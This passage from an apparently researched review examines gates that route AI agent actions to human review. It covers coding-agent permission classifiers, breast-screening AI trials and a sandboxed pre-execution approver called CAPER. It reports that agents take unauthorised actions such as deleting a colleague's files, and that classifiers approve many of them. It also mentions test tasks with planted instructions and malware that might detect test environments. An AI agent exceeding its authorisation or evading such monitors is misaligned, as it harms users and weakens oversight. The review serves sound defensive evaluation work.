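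The gate had few examples of useful hand-overs to learn from. The language model gave the best recommendations for only 49 of the 500 users, so each training round, with 350 users, contained about 34. At one threshold, the gate found fewer than 3% of the useful hand-overs. The test also put the language model at a disadvantage, because the held-back film was among its options for only 36.4% of users. Choosing the better recommender for every user would have reached 0.584, a large gain, but a gate can't necessarily learn to make those choices.

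A different learned combination did help. It scored each film using all the recommenders' lists instead of picking one whole list. With only the lightweight recommenders, it matched BM25 at 0.254. With the language model added for 70.2% of requests, it reached 0.295, although the language model alone scored only 0.162. A source that is weak alone can therefore improve a combination if the combination has learned how much weight to give it.

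Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, reports similarly disappointing results for a system that answers business questions from a database and should sometimes ask for clarification or decline. A fitted confidence model did worse than the hand-weighted formula it replaced. A routing policy that had helped on the cases used to tune it made the system decline too often on new ones. The system responded correctly on 53.7% of 80 test tasks with the routing policy and 56.2% without it. The difference is only two tasks, but it gives no reason to keep the policy.

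More data doesn't help much if a signal is misleading. In a simulation by Shaikh, a learned estimate of when to ask for help became less accurate as more of the signals were confidently wrong, and the system then asked for help less often. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) finds that learned combinations sometimes help and sometimes hurt, and recommends testing them for each model and dataset.

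### Delay, upkeep and missing signals

A gate that runs five checks at the same time takes as long as the slowest one, while running them one after another adds their times together. A veto rule can end the sequence at the first failure, so it makes sense to put a quick permission lookup before a slow AI judge. This saves little time when nearly all actions are harmless, because a harmless action has to pass every check. Auto mode avoids most of this delay by running its slower second stage only on actions that the first stage has flagged.

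When a check changes an action, earlier checks may have to run again. Suppose a refund passes a spending check at $40, and a later check corrects the item's price to $2,000. The gate then has to repeat the spending check. In one of Besanson's simulations, with 10,164 purchasing decisions, checking only once let through 239 actions that broke a rule after a correction, while repeating the checks let through none. Besanson built the simulation to contain this problem, so its frequency there doesn't predict how often it occurs in real systems. Reversing the order of two corrections also changed the result in 86 of 243 test combinations.

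Detectors also need maintenance after the gate is in use. In one of Yang's test runs, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model than requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each answer. Even the same recorded version raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one run and 76 in another under different test conditions. Under a veto rule, a change like that in one detector can overload the reviewers, so an organization should log the model's name and remeasure the false-alarm rate whenever the name changes.

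Improving one check may not improve the whole gate. Yang added patterns for cloud systems, which lowered the miss rate of the text patterns from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when the text patterns were combined with any three of the judges, the new patterns caught no additional harmful actions, because the judges already caught the same ones. The shop would still have to maintain the new patterns and deal with any false alarms they caused.

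A signal may be unavailable because a database is down or a model times out. If a weighted score counts the missing warning as zero, an outage in the permission database lowers the score by up to 0.45 and makes every refund look safer. Counting it as a full warning adds 0.45 to every request's score, which still stays below the 0.60 threshold unless another warning applies. A learned combination needs training on cases with missing signals, which Abdelkader and colleagues list as an open problem for learned methods.

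Several veto designs treat an unknown result as a reason not to act. In Zabolotnii's design, an unknown result on a required check blocks the action. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) sends an action to a person when required evidence is missing or no rule covers the case, unless a rule already forbids the action. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026), a design for controlling wireless networks, rejects an action if any check vetoes it and refers it to a person if the checks give mixed results or none.

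This is safer for payments, but every additional signal is another service that can fail. If five services are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, and fail independently, at least one is down 2.5% of the time, or about 36 minutes a day. During that time, a gate that requires all five signals sends every refund to a person, including the 700 easy ones that the agent almost always gets right.

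## How many harmful actions gates have stopped

At a threshold of 0.90, the shop's gate passes 300 refund requests to a person, and those requests contain 70 of the agent's 84 mistakes. Reporting this as 70 harmful actions stopped would overstate the gate's effect. A random sample of 300 requests would have contained about 25 of the mistakes, so the confidence score accounts for only about 45 of the 70. And if the reviewer notices half of the 70 mistakes, only 35 are stopped.

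A fair test of how much harm a gate prevents needs four things:

- A run without the gate. Some blocked actions would have done no harm, and an agent that can't do damage one way may do it another way. The test should compare the harm at the end of the task with and without the gate, instead of counting blocked actions.
- The same deferral rate for every gate in the comparison, since more reviews usually mean less harm even if the gate chooses the cases badly.
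- Harmless twins of the harmful cases, which differ from them only in what makes them harmful. A gate that blocks every command containing "delete" catches many dangerous commands, but the twins reveal that it can't tell them from safe ones.
- A count of the reviewer's errors. The 1,053 paid testers that Willison writes about refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. A gate that sent such people every dangerous command would have a perfect record on paper and would prevent about one in seven.

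### Breast screening with one reader or two

The largest trials of gates that use a single score come from breast screening, where the error to avoid is a missed cancer. In ordinary Swedish and German screening, two radiologists read every mammogram.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas in the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The score therefore determined only whether a second radiologist read the examination.

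*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results. Its main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. These are the closest thing in screening to harmful actions that a gate let through. The table also includes detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* and interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

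| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group had 44.2% less reading to do. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the true difference could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. The trial is therefore good evidence that most women can safely have one reader with AI support instead of two without it, but not that this reduces the number of missed cancers.

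Based on the published percentages, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still help some women, but some of the tumours might never have caused harm.

MASAI can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of marking the images. A woman with a score of 3 had one radiologist who could see the marks, instead of two who couldn't. The trial also didn't assign second readers at random in any group, so it doesn't measure how well the score works for deciding who gets one.

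### Confident cases marked, uncertain ones left alone

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The AI system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, marked the most suspicious 1.5% for an alert, and left the rest untagged. Radiologists read every examination, including those tagged as normal.

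With this alert, the machine checks the person's decision instead of the other way round. A radiologist first reads the images without it. If the radiologist judges an examination normal but the system classifies it as highly suspicious, the system displays the alert, marks the region and asks for a second look. In the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times. The radiologists changed their assessment 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and at publication nobody knew how many of those women had cancer.

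Overall, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Radiologists called women back for more tests at about the same rate in both groups (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). Much of the increase was in cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, some of which would never become dangerous. For invasive cancers, the rates were 5.2 and 4.8 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

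These rates depend on a large statistical correction, because PRAIM didn't assign women at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination. Some used it for the examinations tagged as normal and switched to other software for the harder ones, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before the correction, the AI group's detection rate was only about 8% higher. Eisemann and colleagues checked the correction in several ways and got similar results.

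They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less to read, and screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary double reading. That calculation can count only the cancers that screening found, so it leaves out any that the AI tagged as normal and the radiologists also overlooked.

The tags may have made radiologists less careful. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. In the comparison group, where radiologists read without the AI software, they found 25 among 107,164, or about one in 4,300. Chance or the choice of software could explain the difference. But radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others.

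A Spanish study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested a workflow in which no radiologist reads the low-risk examinations. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of all examinations. The abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer gives a detection rate of 7.3 per 1,000, compared with 6.3 under the standard approach. But the recall rate was 14.8% higher, which exceeded the study's preset limit, so more women went through further tests.

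A score can also select people for an additional test. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women with negative mammograms but high AI risk scores. The rate of "early detection failure" (the trial's term) among women who also had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. This comparison measures the value of the scan for women with high scores, but not how many more failures the score prevents than another way of choosing the same number of women.

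More evidence is coming from a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening in England, which will include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### Ambiguous requests to a coding agent

Researchers can see at once whether a coding agent deleted the wrong files, so tests of these agents don't need years of follow-up. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues published *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cleaning up old files, in which the goal was clear but the exact targets, the scope or the risk was not. An answer key defined what the agent was allowed to change.

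The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation, partly because 93 of the 253 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running its classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

The classifier blocked 29.7% of the actions it should have stopped and 31.9% of the actions it should have allowed. A gate that blocked three in ten actions at random would have done about as well on these requests.

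Anthropic's own miss rate of 17% comes from 52 real cases of overreach that people noticed because the actions went visibly too far. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote unclear requests, and their 81.0% miss rate also counts actions that never reached the classifier. They say the rates differ because the workloads differ. Neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use, which depends on how often developers make requests as unclear as those Ji and colleagues wrote.

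Auto mode has also changed since April. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on a newer version of Claude Code and on two similar products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Each has a model that approves or blocks the agent's actions.

| Product | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
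|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code's 54% comes from only 24 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 72%, and may not be better than the 70.3% from April. None of the three products blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

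Using a stronger model as the approver didn't solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but its false alarms on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. The stronger model had refused all 197 requests for a detailed second judgement, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

### When the request leaves out the rule

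Unstated rules explain most of the misses more simply than a weak classifier does. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. The agent deleted a colleague's files, and the classifier approved. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the study by Yang and colleagues, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

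Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and had the classifiers judge the same actions again. Claude Code now missed 8% of the unauthorised actions, Qwen Code 20%, and Codex 20% in one run and 26% in another. None blocked more than 3% of the authorised actions. The high miss rates on the original requests therefore mostly reflect a gap between what users wrote and what the answer key assumed they meant. A developer might have known the unstated rule and refused, but neither study tested people.

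The value of other signals also depended on the rule. Information about who owns a file, for example, helps only if the gate is also told whose files the agent may delete. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same set of actions. Without the rule, adding the results of earlier commands and details such as each file's owner barely changed the miss rate, which went from 58% to 59%. With the rule, the same additions lowered it from 9% to 1%.

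Codex's remaining errors show the danger of letting one signal make up for another. Its classifier rates both the user's authorisation and the action's risk. In the second run with the rules stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions. It blocked all 46 of those it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, it noted in its explanation that the action was small, limited or reversible. If low authorisation alone had been enough to block an action, the misses would have fallen from 22 to 6. The published ratings don't cover authorised actions, so they don't show how many more false alarms this change would cause.

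The largest reduction in harm came from telling the agents the rules. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks ended with unauthorised changes, as did 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the rules stated, the agents proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs, so the gate had nothing to stop. These rules were correct and complete because they came from the answer key, whereas users who write their own will leave some out.

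### Running the command first

Even with an exact record of what the user authorised, a gate can't always predict a command's effects from its text. For example, "make clean" runs instructions stored in a file called a Makefile, so it may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

CAPER (October 2026) deals with this by running each command before deciding on it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe how it works:

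1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records what happens and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It reduces the recording to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output, and reads of passwords or other protected data.
4. An approver, which is a language model and not a person, reads the user's task, the history so far, the command and the report. It then allows or blocks the command.
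5. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try something safer.

In one test, a user asked the agent to run a database migration with the command "make migrate", which also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed it. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because it removed data without a backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

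Wu and colleagues used two collections of tasks. SABER contains 682 tasks in which a legitimate request can lead the agent to do damage, such as leaking a password or deleting data. In 275 of them, a file or a tool's output contains planted instructions. In 174, the agent is likely to make a mistake on a reasonable request, and in 233, the user's request is dangerous given the state of the project.

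The second collection, YoloFS-Ext, contains 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool. The tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file it should have left alone. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request, command and files, but in the twin the tool does only its job. Blocking that command in a twin is therefore a false alarm.

CAPER was compared with six existing systems. CARE applies fixed rules and uses a model for unclear cases. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models that check the text of a request or command. YoloFS never blocks anything, but after each command it lists the changes so that the agent can undo them. The sixth system is auto mode.

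| Gate | SABER tasks harmed | SABER commands blocked | YoloFS-Ext tasks harmed | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | – | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 11.6% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 22.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 4.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 10.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | – | 35.3% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 10.1% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
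| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 24.8% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 23.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CAPER prevented about two-thirds of the harm that occurred on SABER without a gate. Most SABER tasks ended without harm even when nothing checked the agent, but that depends heavily on the agent. All the rows in the table use GLM-5.3-Flash. An older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did harm in 52.7% of SABER tasks without a gate. Switching from DeepSeek-V3.2 to GLM-5.3-Flash prevented more harm than any gate in the table.

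Auto mode's 14.8% isn't directly comparable with the 19.7% for no gate, because auto mode ran inside Claude Code and the ungated agent ran in a simpler program. The fairest comparison with auto mode is CAPER inside Claude Code, with the same agent and approver model, where CAPER reduced the share of harmed tasks by about a third on SABER and by almost nine-tenths on YoloFS-Ext.

Counting blocks can overstate how much harm a gate prevents. On YoloFS-Ext, TS-Guard blocked at least one command in 86.8% of the tasks, yet more tasks ended in harm than with no gate. It stopped the harmful command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks. Perhaps many of its other blocks stopped commands that the agent would have used to inspect the tool first.

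YoloFS also did slightly worse than no gate on SABER, because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent. On YoloFS-Ext, where every change was reversible, the outcome depended on whether the agent undid anything. It did so in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the other 36.

With CAPER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of SABER tasks, down from 57.4% without a gate. It declined or asked the user in 19.1%, up from 9.1%, and in 25.5%, up from 13.7%, it did no harm but neither finished the task nor declined it. So in most cases where CAPER prevented harm, the agent did not finish the task. On YoloFS-Ext, by contrast, safe completions rose from 17.6% to 60.8%, because the agent could usually do the job without the faulty tool.

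### Predicted and observed effects

CAPER's approver gets more information than a text-based gate does, and it is also a capable model, so either fact could explain the results. Wu and colleagues separated the two by giving the same model different information about the YoloFS-Ext tasks. In one version, a model read the command and the files it used, then predicted what would happen.

| What the approver sees | Dangerous tasks harmed | Harmless twins blocked |
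|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Request, history and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command only, with observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Predictions prevented at least as much harm as observations (the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks), so prediction would have looked like the better method if the test hadn't included the harmless twins. But the approver blocked most of those twins when it was given predictions, because the predictions left it unsure. It blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read. With observed effects, it blocked one twin out of 102.

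Surprisingly, the approver did best without seeing the user's request (last row). This is probably because the harm in YoloFS-Ext is simple. The tool always destroys a file that nobody asked it to touch, so the report of effects is almost enough to identify the harm. When a user does want files deleted, the approver needs the request to tell which deletions are wrong.

A capable approver still matters. Reporting observed effects to a weaker model cut the share of twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The model approved more readily but was no better at recognising damage in the report.

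Running a command in advance works only if the gate can undo it. CAPER can restore files but can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so it switches the network off. The shop couldn't use it to try out a refund unless the payment system had a test mode. A malicious program might also detect the test environment and delay its harmful actions, and neither collection of tasks includes an attacker who tries this. The delay and cost are modest, though. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, and the whole system cost about 2 cents per SABER task.

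Wu and colleagues ran each system once. They also revised SABER's scoring, which had counted some harmless commands as harmful. Under the original scoring, harm remained in 9.0% of tasks with CAPER and 16.0% with auto mode, so the revision doesn't explain CAPER's lead.

No person reviewed anything in these tests. CAPER blocked about 1,400 commands on SABER, more than two per task, and returned them to the agent. If it had sent them to a developer instead, that person would have had a lot of prompts to answer. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether people would decide better if they saw the report. That seems worth testing, since a list of the files a command deletes is much easier to judge than the command itself.

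### Comparing gates at the same deferral rate

The studies of screening and of coding agents each meet some of the requirements for a fair test:

| Study | Compared with no gate | Same deferral rate | Harmless cases | Reviewers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Yes, by random assignment | Only one gate tested | Healthy women | Counted |
| PRAIM | Yes, but radiologists chose | Only one gate tested | Healthy women | Partly counted |
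| Ji and colleagues | No, judged single actions | Only one gate tested | Authorised actions | No reviewer |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | No | Twins in one of two collections | No reviewer |

None of these studies shows how much more harm several signals would prevent than confidence alone with the same number of reviews. DEGRE's test compared the two approaches across all levels of coverage, but it counted wrong diagnoses on stored images, not harm to patients. The test of LEASH matched the number of hand-overs only when comparing it with random hand-overs. Zabolotnii's study gave both rules the same three detectors, and the test of the Regret-Dominance Gate on recorded runs included no harmless tasks. The studies can still identify signals that are worth adding.

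SABER comes closest to such a comparison, though unintentionally. TS-Guard stops a command when a single risk score reaches 0.5. It blocked 22.8% of commands, almost the same share as CAPER, but 18.8% of tasks ended in harm with TS-Guard, compared with 6.7% with CAPER. TS-Guard's score estimates risk rather than confidence, and the two gates use different models, so CAPER's additional information may explain only part of the difference.

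The test of observed effects on YoloFS-Ext is stronger evidence for adding a signal, because the approver model stayed the same. The rates of blocking differed, but that matters less because observed effects reduced both harm and false alarms, which moving a threshold can't do. The approver also outputs a confidence score for each decision, but Wu and colleagues didn't use it to compare every version at the same rate of blocking, including a gate based on confidence alone.

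Twin test cases could test other signals in the same way. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) does this for authorisation. Each of its 40 test scenarios appears with four different sets of permissions, so a gate that checks only the operation can't give the correct result in every case.

Measuring real harm is much harder because it is rare. MASAI followed more than 100,000 women and recorded only 175 interval cancers, too few to establish whether AI support reduced them. Tests of gates for agents would have the same problem. Suppose two gates defer equally often, but one misses 17% of harmful actions and the other misses 10%. If each gate were tested on a different set of actions, each set would need about 370 harmful actions to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, each gate would have to be tested on about 370,000 actions, and someone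 would have to find the harmful ones among those the gate allowed.

PRAIM suggests a design that requires less reviewing. Its AI system made a prediction for every woman, including those whose radiologists never saw the prediction. A company could similarly let one gate make the decisions while a second runs in the background on the same actions, with both set to defer the same share of actions to a human. The gates would agree on most actions, and those can't affect which gate is better, so careful reviewers would need to examine only a random sample of the actions on which the gates disagree.
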